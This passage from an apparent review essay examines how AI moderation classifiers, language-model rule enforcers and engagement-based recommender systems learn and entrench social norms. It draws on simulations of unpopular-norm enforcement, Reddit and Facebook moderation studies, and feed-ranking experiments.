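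*NormGym* offers somewhat more encouraging results on habits. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had mastered, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the actual norm, though on one of the other two it read the pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way. This test was easier than the one in *Reading the Room*, because a red X marks the exact move that broke the norm, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message. Even with such clear signals, 43 percent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses were neither stated nor implied by the norm.

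Still, the evidence is visible in the café. A learner that gave proper weight to what happens to everyone would see which acts draw an X, and the Classifier Norm Model already trains on a record of everyone's sanctions. Newer language models may well do better too.

### When members misjudge each other

A learner could avoid both mistakes and predict perfectly what a community punishes without knowing whether its members support the rule. The members themselves may not know whether others support it. Pluralistic ignorance can sustain itself because members comply with a norm they dislike when it seems popular, and their compliance makes it seem popular to others.

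*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) collects several examples of people misjudging what others in their group think. A 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. In the late 1960s, white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. A machine that learned from either group's public behaviour would have had much the same evidence as the group's members, and would probably have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

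A norm that people privately reject can be fragile if they comply with it but don't enforce it. In Hans Christian Andersen's tale, everyone praises the emperor's invisible clothes until a child laughs at his nakedness, and the pretence collapses. The pretence would be much harder to end if the people who see no clothes also punished the child.

### How opponents come to enforce a norm

Centola and colleagues suggest that people enforce a rule they wish would disappear because they are afraid others will notice they comply only to fit in. True believers despise impostors, and punishing someone else is an easy way to look sincere.

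They built this idea into a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always comply. They press their neighbours to comply as well, but only while at least two of the eight deviate. All the other agents privately oppose the norm, with a strength of conviction S between 0 and 0.38. Each opponent takes the share of its neighbours who press for compliance and subtracts the share who press for deviance. Call the result P. The opponent then

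- complies if P > S
- complies and also presses others to comply if P > S + 0.125

The extra 0.125 represents the burden of enforcing. For instance, an opponent with S = 0.2 gives in when two neighbours press for compliance and none press against it (P = 0.25). If three press for compliance (P = 0.375), it becomes an enforcer.

At the start, all agents act on their private beliefs and nobody enforces anything. Five believers scattered at random don't spread the norm, because an opponent with one believing neighbour feels a pressure of only 0.125, and opponents enforce only when the pressure exceeds S + 0.125. But if three believers are side by side, some opponents have all three as neighbours, and about two thirds of opponents will enforce under that much pressure. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on the next agents, until nearly everyone complies and enforces. Adding an equal number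 of opponents with unshakeable convictions didn't stop the spread.

The norm spreads because agents see only their own neighbourhood, where believers seem more common than they are in the whole population. When every agent could see all the others, believers had to make up about a third of the population to have much effect. Replacing more than about 1 percent of local ties with random ones weakened the spread, and replacing more than 10 percent prevented it.

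However, seeing everything helps only before the norm has taken over. Once all agents enforce it, none of them gains by stopping alone, even if they can all see each other and none of them believes in the norm. A machine with a complete record of that population would find that everyone complies with the norm and enforces it.

Sincere supporters of a norm can punish less than agents who don't believe in it. In one run, by step 80 every agent was enforcing the norm except the true believers, its only sincere supporters, who had stopped because they had no one left to correct. Ranking the agents by how much they punished would have put the true believers at the bottom.

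In this run, opponents who had enforced the norm for long enough also began to believe in it, and this weakened the norm. The converts had no insincerity left to hide, so they had less reason to punish others, and their new convictions were too weak to give them much urge to do so. Once they stopped punishing, enforcement fell far below its peak. By step 600, two thirds of the population refused to comply, even though the norm had more sincere supporters than at the start.

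Centola and colleagues present the model as a thought experiment, not a realistic picture of a community. It leaves out, for example, that people confide in their friends. A study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives found that close local ties gave residents a more accurate idea of the norm, because friends admitted to each other that they broke the rules. The model also assumes that opponents under pressure will punish others, which a sceptic would doubt.

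### Punishing in public, disagreeing in private

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested that assumption on students. In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine and graded them from A to F. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and cup C contained the same wine with added vinegar. Before grading, each student saw the grades of four computer-generated tasters, who gave high grades to cup A and graded cup B even lower than cup C. After the student had graded the wines, a fifth invented taster gave cups A and B the same top grade.

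The students then graded each other's skill at judging wine. Half of them, chosen at random, graded anonymously, and the others graded in front of the group. The researchers reasoned that anonymous grades would reflect what students really thought, while public grades would also reflect the wish to look sincere.

Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 went along with the group and graded cup B below the identical cup A. These students favoured the dissenter when they graded the tasters anonymously, but favoured the four who had been wrong when they graded them publicly. Students who hadn't gone along with the group favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

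Some of the 27 may honestly have preferred cup A, since another 11 students graded cup B higher. But that wouldn't explain why students who had gone along with the group judged the dissenter more harshly in public than in private. They had graded the wines before learning whether their grades for the other tasters would be public.

The second experiment replaced the wine with a meaningless essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as a hoax. The researchers attributed it to an invented Harvard professor. Of the 76 students, 16 graded the essay privately and gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A counts as 4. The other 60 graded it publicly, after four invented readers had praised it, and gave it an average of 2.73. Students who joined in the praise graded a lone critic about the same as the other readers when grading anonymously, but lower when the group could see.

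These are mild punishments among strangers, and the researchers tried hard to make the students nervous, for example by telling the wine tasters that a face-to-face discussion would follow. There also seem to be limits to what people will go along with. In a pilot study with 18 people, the invented tasters praised the vinegary wine, and the participants rejected their verdict. The experiments show that people will punish a view they privately share, at least when they are a little unsure of it, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

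A third experiment found that enforcing a norm makes a person's support for it look genuine. Willer and colleagues warn that such enforcement may also fool researchers, who would then underestimate how many norms are unpopular. But *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, by Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, points to cases in which onlookers readily suspect that an enforcer has something to hide.

### Why a longer record of punishments isn't enough

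Two communities can have identical public records, in which the same acts draw the same punishments from the same number of people, but different reasons for punishing. Members of one may want the rule, while most members of the other would prefer to drop it and punish only to avoid suspicion. A system that learns only from the record must draw the same conclusion about both. A longer record or a better algorithm would make it more accurate about what each community punishes, but wouldn't show it whether the members want the rule. The Classifier Norm Model rewards agents for punishing whatever the group already punishes, so they would learn to enforce the rule even where most members don't want it.

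In the simulation, believers punish less once everyone complies, while insincere enforcers keep going. Harsh punishment in a real community where hardly anyone breaks the rule could therefore be a warning sign that the enforcers are insincere. This sign is ambiguous, though, because people also keep punishing when others would punish them for stopping, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. That can happen whether or not they like the rule.

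Willer and colleagues could separate the students' opinions from their posturing only because half of the students graded their peers anonymously. A machine would need similar evidence, such as a private survey, because people's public behavior doesn't reliably show the difference between what they punish and what they want.

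## How automated moderation learns and enforces community rules

Software that removes posts from an online platform usually works from a log of what moderators removed in the past, a list of written rules, or both. It rarely has a private survey to use.

Much of the research on such software concerns Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits. Pringle (2026), in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*, reports that unpaid volunteers moderate all of them. They write their community's rules and remove posts and comments that break them. Removal is a sanction because it takes away the author's audience. The volunteers have far too much to read. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, mention more than 2 billion comments in 2020.

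Reddit moderators have long used Automod, a tool that looks for words, phrases or patterns they have listed by hand. Newer software can also judge comments that nobody anticipated. One design is a classifier trained on past removals to predict whether moderators would remove a new comment. The other is a language model that reads a written rule and judges whether a comment breaks it. Both can make a community stricter than its moderators intended. The classifier can remove every comment of a kind that moderators disagree about, and the language model can enforce a written rule that they had stopped enforcing.

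### How a split decision becomes a ban

To build a classifier, an operator takes a log of comments and labels each one 1 if moderators removed it and 0 if they left it up. Training adjusts a neural network until its score for a comment is close to the share of similar comments that moderators removed. The operator then picks a cut-off, and the software removes every new comment that scores above it. Those removals enter the same log as the moderators' removals. When the operator retrains the classifier on the log, perhaps to keep up with new slang, it learns partly from its own decisions.

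Suppose a forum for runners gets 1,000 sarcastic replies to beginners' questions. Some moderators find them rude and others find them funny, so the fate of a reply depends on who is on duty. Together they remove 600. If nothing in the text separates these 600 from the other 400, the classifier has to give all 1,000 the same score p. With the cross-entropy loss from the Classifier Norm Model, the average loss is

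L(p) = −[0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)]

which is smallest at p = 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software removes all of the next 1,000 sarcastic replies. The new training set contains 1,000 removals and no exceptions, so retraining pushes the score towards 1. If the moderators had removed 400 replies, the score would have been 0.4, the software would have removed none of the next 1,000, and retraining would have pushed the score towards 0.

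The difference has grown from 200 removals to 1,000. The same would happen if one group of moderators had removed 510 replies and another 490. The forum's moderators never agreed to ban sarcasm, but anyone who looks at the new log will think they all did.

This result depends on several assumptions, and real systems will often break some of them:

- The classifier can't tell the replies apart. If moderators had removed only sarcasm that mentions a beginner's weight, a good classifier would find the pattern and remove roughly the right 600.
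- The software decides every case and nobody reverses it. Appeals and human review would put some of the disagreement back into the log.
- The operator retrains on new decisions only. If the old ones stay in the training set, it contains 1,600 removals out of 2,000 after one round and 2,600 out of 3,000 after two. The score then rises more slowly, to 0.8 and then 0.87.
- Members keep posting sarcastic replies. If the removals put them off, the log gains few new examples of any kind.

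An operator who worries about wrongful removals might set the cut-off at 0.9. The software would then leave up all of the sarcastic replies, and after retraining it would treat them as entirely acceptable, although the moderators had removed most of them. When moderators remove only some posts of a given kind, the loop pushes enforcement towards removing all of them or none, depending partly on the cut-off.

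The loop can also hide a change in moderators' views. Suppose the moderators become more tolerant of sarcasm and would now remove only 300 of every 1,000 sarcastic replies. If the software removes all 1,000 before any moderator sees them, nobody decides to keep the other 700, and the log still contains only removals, as if sarcasm were banned entirely. Training only on human decisions would avoid this, as long as people still make some.

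Even a single round of training can exaggerate a norm. Removals are rare, so researchers often build training sets with as many removed comments as kept ones. As with the rare zaps in the Classifier Norm Model, a classifier trained this way can treat a kind of comment as forbidden even though moderators usually allow it. An operator can correct for this by raising the cut-off for removal, but only if they know the correction is needed.

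### What classifiers have picked up from people

Researchers worried about AI systems inheriting norms well before today's language models. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues used about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten paid workers had rated each comment for toxicity (roughly, whether it was rude enough to drive someone out of the discussion). Binns and colleagues trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture, then tested each on ratings from both groups.

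The classifiers trained on men's or women's ratings caught 46 to 47 percent of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42 to 43 percent of those that women did. It hardly mattered whose ratings a classifier had learned from. Even those trained on women's ratings matched men's judgements better, which suggests that the gap was not a bias inherited from male raters. Women agreed with each other somewhat less than men did, which may have made their collective judgement harder to predict. The experiment is therefore rather weak evidence that a classifier takes on the norms of the people whose ratings it learned from, at least when the groups differ as little as these did.

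Binns and colleagues also argue that even if all raters agree, a classifier judges new speech by what people found acceptable in the past. They point out that a healthy public sphere has to be able to prohibit speech it used to accept and relax existing prohibitions.

Paid raters are also outsiders who may not share the community's idea of rudeness. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues therefore studied the comments that Reddit's moderators removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they saved comments from 100 of the largest subreddits as people posted them, then checked 24 hours later which ones had disappeared. This gave them the text of about 2.8 million removed comments.

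*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used these data to look for norms that nearly all the communities share. The researchers ran removed comments through 100 classifiers, one for each subreddit. If at least 85 would have removed a comment, they counted it as breaking a shared norm. They found eight such norms, including ones against personal attacks, racist or homophobic hate speech and pornographic links.

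A system that enforced only these shared norms would miss much of what makes communities different. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the eight norms to measure misbehaviour on 97 subreddits and deliberately left out comments that broke only a local rule. The paper acknowledges a tension between local norms and those that most of Reddit shares.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) examines local norms, using the same removals to extract criteria that moderators apply but don't write down. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each subreddit. During training, the model splits a comment into a randomly chosen stretch of text and the rest, scores the two parts separately, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Training on fragments teaches the model to score even a short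 phrase on its own, so the researchers could compare communities by running the same phrases through every model.

Two communities can both ask their members to be civil and still differ greatly in what they remove. The word "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56 across subreddits. According to Kim and colleagues, users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games, a community about video games, but only 0.58 in r/politics, where mentions of him would be expected. One vulgar phrase scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.93 in r/history.

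A table of phrases is easier to inspect than a neural network, and moderators could use one to notice habits they weren't aware of. But a high score shows only that a phrase often appears in removed comments, not that moderators object to it. A program that removed every comment containing "Russian" would silence people discussing news from Moscow. The newcomer in *Reading the Room* made the same mistake when he or she took a colleague's favourite symbol for the group's rule. The scores also come from a balanced dataset, so a word's score of 0.96 doesn't mean moderators removed 96 percent of the comments containing it.

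Kim and colleagues found that a classifier can predict moderators' decisions fairly well, but they tested their models on old comments rather than in a live community, so they couldn't tell whether the feedback loop occurs in practice. The conditions for a loop may already have existed, though, because moderators were using Automod before anyone trained these models, and a log of removals can mix Automod's decisions with the moderators' own.

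### Enforcing what the rule is meant to forbid

A language model that reads a community's rules doesn't need a log of removals. Park and colleagues developed a forerunner of this approach using Reddit comments that moderators had removed for breaking a specific rule. They trained a model to predict from a comment and the text of a rule whether the comment broke that rule. To make the prediction depend on the rule, they also paired removed comments with rules they hadn't broken, such as a comment advertising a referral code with a rule against politics. Such a model can in principle apply a rule that wasn't in its training data, but it still learns what counts as a violation from past removals.

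Today's language models can work without that training. In August 2026, Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses them to judge whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a community's rule. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool over the preceding months. Moderators still write the rules, and they can choose whether to use the tool and whether it sends suspected violations to their review queue, filters them or removes them without human review. Reddit says in its announcement, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, that moderators can also choose which rules to enforce automatically, preview the effect and read logs of what the tool did.

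Reddit made Rules Hub available to all newly created communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026, but said the tool wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) explains that Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, but that Reddit won't change a community's current setup until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

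Starting with new communities makes technical sense because they have no past removals for a classifier to learn from, whereas a language model can start moderating on the first day. But software may then enforce the founder's written rules before members have developed customs of their own.

What moderators remove can differ greatly from what a community's written rules prohibit. Kim and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a subreddit's removals with ChatGPT, which they gave either the subreddit's name or its name and official rules. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed and the share of removed comments that the program flagged. A perfect program scores 1. Because half of the comments in a balanced dataset are removals, a program that flagged everything would score about 0.67.

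| Program | Average of 97 subreddits | r/fantasyfootball | r/Games | r/conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the subreddit's removals | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT with the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT with the name and written rules | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Kim and colleagues picked the three communities shown here because the trained classifier did much better in them. The written rules helped in these communities, but on average they didn't help at all. Kim and colleagues offer two reasons: most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already recognised as unwelcome, and the criteria behind the more specific rules often can't be worked out from their wording.

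Part of the classifiers' lead may come from the data. The kept comments date from October and November 2016 and the removed ones from a longer period, so a classifier could gain a little accuracy by recognizing topics from those two months. Language models have also improved enormously since then, and Rules Hub would probably do better than the version of ChatGPT in this comparison. But even a better model can't find criteria in a rule that doesn't state them. If a rule only asks people to be civil, the model has to rely on ideas of civility from its training, which may not match the community's.

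Whether a mismatch with past removals is a fault depends on the norm. A model that reads the rule doesn't learn moderators' unwritten prejudices from the log, and it avoids the loop that turned 600 removals into 1,000. Moderators can also change what it enforces by editing a sentence. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the written rule is a classification institution, and a community can revise it much more easily than a custom. A classifier trained on removals would keep enforcing the old norm until the log contained enough new decisions.

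Automated moderation is risky when it revives rules that people have stopped enforcing. Park and colleagues found that moderators don't enforce most of their communities' written rules. Some of these rules may never come up. Moderators probably ignore others because nobody cares about them any more, and ignoring a rule is one of the easiest ways for a community to abandon it. A language model told to enforce such a rule would apply it to every post, including the kinds that moderators had allowed for years.

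Rules Hub partly protects against this because moderators switch on each rule themselves and can first test it on old posts. If a forgotten rule would have removed hundreds of posts that nobody minded, the test should reveal that. But if the old practice was bad, moderators who keep rewording a rule until its test results match their past decisions will bring the old norm back, even though no classifier ever learned it.

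Both safeguards work only if moderators take the time to use them. Pringle describes a Reddit group where communities recruit moderators, often asking for about three hours a day. Volunteers with that workload have a strong incentive to choose automatic removal and not read the logs.

### What automated removal does to behaviour

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied what happens to people after software removes content. They analysed 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the United States wrote over three months in 2022.

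Facebook's software scores each comment on how likely it is to break the company's policy on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the software hides the comment, so readers see it only if they choose to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments that scored just below a threshold with others just above it. These comments are nearly alike, but the software treats them differently, so the comparison comes close to a randomized experiment. The method, called a regression discontinuity design, accounted for user reports and other systems that sometimes override the score.

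Deleting people's comments on Facebook led them to post fewer comments that the platform later hid or deleted. At first they also posted less overall, but this wore off while the drop in rule-breaking lasted, which suggests that they had learned to avoid violations and not just to stay away. Other participants also broke the rules less in threads that had 20 or fewer comments before the deletion, but the effect in longer threads was not statistically significant. Hiding a comment had small effects that could have been due to chance.

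The effect on other participants is surprising because Facebook doesn't tell them when it deletes something. Unlike the agents in the berry game, who learned the norm from the public record of zaps, they couldn't have learned it from the sanction. More likely, they never saw the provocation, so they had nothing to get angry about. This fits Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' view that deletion keeps conversations from derailing.

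These results apply to borderline comments, since the method compares only those near a threshold. Rule-breaking is also measured by Facebook's own enforcement, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

More importantly for entrenchment, the study measures compliance rather than norm change. Someone who stops posting threats after a warning may now think threats are wrong, believe that others disapprove of threats, or only want to keep the account. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask people what they think and what they expect of others, before and after the software starts to enforce a rule. They could also switch enforcement off in some communities and see whether the behaviour returns.

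The software could probably also deter people from breaking a harmful rule. A warning is unpleasant whatever the rule, and in Boyd and Richerson's model, whether people obey a rule doesn't depend on how beneficial it is. But most people presumably support a ban on threats. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that moderation can backfire when people find a decision unfair, and enforcing a rule that many members privately reject might backfire more often.

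### Whose norm the software enforces

According to Reddit's sitewide policy, moderators shape a community's culture explicitly through the rules they enforce, and members shape it implicitly through their votes and discussions. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed with the state of California, calls this approach "akin to a democracy". However, both designs of moderation software learn from moderators, who wrote the rules that a language model reads and made most of the decisions in the log.

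Moderators don't necessarily represent the members. Binns and colleagues note that Reddit moderators may appoint themselves, whereas Wikipedia chooses its moderators through partly democratic procedures. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Pringle that moderators like their independence from the company and described their attitude as "This is our community, we set the rules". These moderators are a handful of volunteers, and their communities can have a great many members.

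That isn't always a problem. Moderators often know a community better than anyone else, and members who dislike their rules can start another subreddit. A community may also need rules that its members would sometimes vote against. But moderators and members can disagree, as they did recently on r/opensource, a community for people who develop or use freely shared software.

Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that in October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource barred AI projects and added rules that kept many people who maintain a project alone from sharing their work. The rules set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, and required its creator to speak English. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), which openly opposes the ban, writes in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*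 that the backlash soon led to a promise to revisit the rules. Three days after the announcement, the moderators were talking about exceptions that the rules didn't contain.

If a tool like Rules Hub had been enforcing the text of those rules at the time, it would have turned away a developer who had maintained a useful program alone for years. Enforcing their intent would have meant following either the sweeping announcement or the moderators' later assurances. Neither choice would have taken account of the members who objected. A human moderator who has second thoughts about a disputed rule can start letting posts through right away, whereas automatic removal continues until someone changes the rule or switches off the tool.

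*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* lists eight shared norms, including one against abusing and criticising moderators. This category includes insults, which most members would probably want removed, and complaints that may be justified. A classifier trained on these removals could learn to remove both. If the moderators enforce a harmful norm, the software would then remove both violations of that norm and arguments against it.

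The newsletter platform Substack offers a tool that lets a newsletter's owner type standards into a text box and automatically hides replies that don't meet them. It exempts contributors, paying subscribers and accounts that the owner follows, unless the owner has deleted their comments before.

Software could learn from members instead, for example from which comments they vote up. Reddit doesn't show who cast a vote, so members have less reason to posture than when they object in public. But votes are also biased, because many members never vote and those who do can often see a comment's current score. Enforcement also limits this evidence. Reddit's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) mentions that the company was already using AI to interpret communities' rules for people who want to contribute. Someone who changes a post on that advice leaves no record of what they wanted to write.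 And when software removes a comment within seconds, members can't vote it up, even if most of them would have.

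## How recommender systems and chatbots reinforce norms

On large platforms, a recommender system (software that chooses and orders the posts in each person's feed) largely determines how many people see a post. Authors gain an audience when their posts rank at the top and lose most of it when their posts rank far down, almost as if a moderator had removed the posts. Ranking therefore works as a sanction, even without a written rule or a moderator.

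### From reactions to reach

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a tweet, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

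Suppose the runners' forum ranks replies to beginners by predicted likes. Six percent of readers like a typical sarcastic reply and five percent like a typical patient one. If readers only look at the top ten replies and there are plenty of sarcastic ones, that one-point gap is enough to make all ten sarcastic. People who write sarcastic replies get likes and write more, while those who write patient ones get no response and may give up. Newcomers see sarcastic replies with likes, so they conclude that regulars are sarcastic and that other people approve. Those are the empirical and normative expectations that support a norm. A real feed would be less one-sided, because it also accounts for each reader's tastes and how recent a post is.

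But people also engage with comments they disapprove of. Someone who replies to a sarcastic comment to scold its author is punishing him, but software that counts replies may show the comment to more people as a result. A feed can therefore either strengthen a community's norm or reward people for breaking it, depending on how members react and which reactions the software counts.

### Learning outrage from likes

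Much of the research on this loop concerns moral outrage, which is anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Expressing outrage at someone is a sanction, so likes for outrage reward people for punishing, rather like the bonus in the Classifier Norm Model. People often seem happy to be seen expressing outrage. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that during surges of outrage, which they call firestorms, non-anonymous commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones.

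In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether likes and shares lead people to express more outrage, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline that forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified the tweets that expressed outrage. When a user's outrage drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. This small effect was even smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

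Users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology. They may have learned to do so from the people around them, but people who express more outrage may also choose to join more extreme networks.

To separate these explanations, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. One group saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, and the other saw only neutral tweets. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice of the first experiment, before anyone had received a like, the group with the outraged feed preferred the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while the group with the neutral feed preferred the neutral tweet by 1.7 to 1.

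In that experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups came to choose them more often. So likes can lead people to depart from a norm they have just observed, at least in a game where the goal is to earn likes and players have no further contact with each other afterwards.

The group with the outraged feed learned less from likes. Brady and colleagues think that people who already know the norm rely less on feedback, which fits the Twitter data, where users in more extreme networks responded less to likes. If so, changing which posts collect likes would help least where a norm is already obvious. In the experiment, however, the group with the outraged feed also had less room to change, because most of its members chose outrage from the start.

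All these results concern what people express. Nobody asked the participants whether they thought outrage was right, and Brady and colleagues point out that they didn't measure the emotion itself.

### How feeds can misrepresent a community

A later study led by Brady compared the outrage people express with the outrage they feel. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the researchers asked people within 15 minutes of tweeting about American politics how outraged they had been while writing. Another 650 people read the tweets and, on average, overestimated the writers' outrage, though they judged happiness more accurately.

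The researchers then built artificial feeds containing more or less outrage. Participants who saw the feed with more outrage thought the average user was angrier. In a further study with the same feeds, participants who saw more outrage also rated new tweets expressing outrage as more socially appropriate for the platform. This last finding is the closest to a social norm, because it concerns what people think is acceptable in a particular community and not just how they feel.

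Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in three of the original paper's five studies. Carriere corrected the error and still reproduced all the reported effects, so the error did not cause them. But the reanalysis used the same participants, so it can't show whether new ones would respond in the same way.

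People can also misjudge how likely others are to punish offensive speech. The political scientists Nicholas Dias, James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans rarely call out offensive speech and retaliate against the speaker, but widely believe that others will, especially supporters of the other party. The Niskanen Center's *How misperceptions and online norms drive cancel culture* discusses their paper. People who expect to be punished may keep quiet even though hardly anyone would punish them.

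In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated the algorithm's tweets as expressing more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings usually vary) and more hostility towards their political opponents (by 0.24). The algorithm's tweets also made them feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

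Users didn't particularly want this. They liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Together with Brady's study of artificial feeds, these results suggest that engagement ranking makes outrage look more normal than it is. But neither study tested the whole claim, because Milli and colleagues didn't ask what users thought others approved of, and Brady's team chose the tweets in its feeds itself.

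Milli and colleagues simulated one possible remedy, ranking tweets by what users say they want to see, with the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the simulation may have missed polite tweets from the other side that users would have been glad to read. Still, a feed that gives people what they ask for could distort their idea of what everyone else thinks.

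### What happens when researchers change the ranking

An audit shows what an algorithm selects, but not how those selections affect people over time. Three experiments changed the feeds of real users and compared those users with others whose feeds stayed the same.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model checked each political post for eight signs of contempt for democracy or for the other party, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's. The first group's exposure to flagged posts fell by 91 percent.

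In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to use X's existing algorithm or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

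All three studies measured how warmly people felt towards each party or its supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The participant counts include people whose feeds didn't change.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
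| Five alternative rankings, combined (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | No significant effect on the gap |
| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | No significant effect on the gap |

Ranking can change feelings a little, but a person can feel warmer towards the other party and still believe that his friends expect him to despise it. Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring that kind of belief when they asked participants how much support they thought partisan violence had. The new rankings had no detectable effect on the answers.

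These experiments are weak evidence that feeds don't affect norms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. More fundamentally, a norm depends on what people expect of each other, and the experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends mostly still saw the usual posts. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. They expect a larger effect, partly because politicians and journalists would start writing for the new ranking.

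Platforms may lose little by trying the new rankings, which reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with two of the five rankings.

The results of Gauthier and colleagues look more like entrenchment. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions towards conservative positions. For instance, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

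A small sample doesn't explain the missing effect, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment. But participants had chosen their original feeds, and the quarter who had opted out of X's default algorithm may have been easier to influence than those who had stayed with it. The experiment also measured political opinions, which can last without anyone enforcing them. It therefore shows that a feed's influence can persist after the feed is turned off, but it doesn't show that a norm persisted.

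### When feeds unsettle a norm

Ranking can also work against conformity, because engagement often goes to unusual content. Brady told Northwestern University that a small minority of the most extreme and politically active users push much of the most extreme content. A feed that amplifies these users can make a rare view look common. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model and a controlled experiment, in which personalized, engagement-based ranking increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

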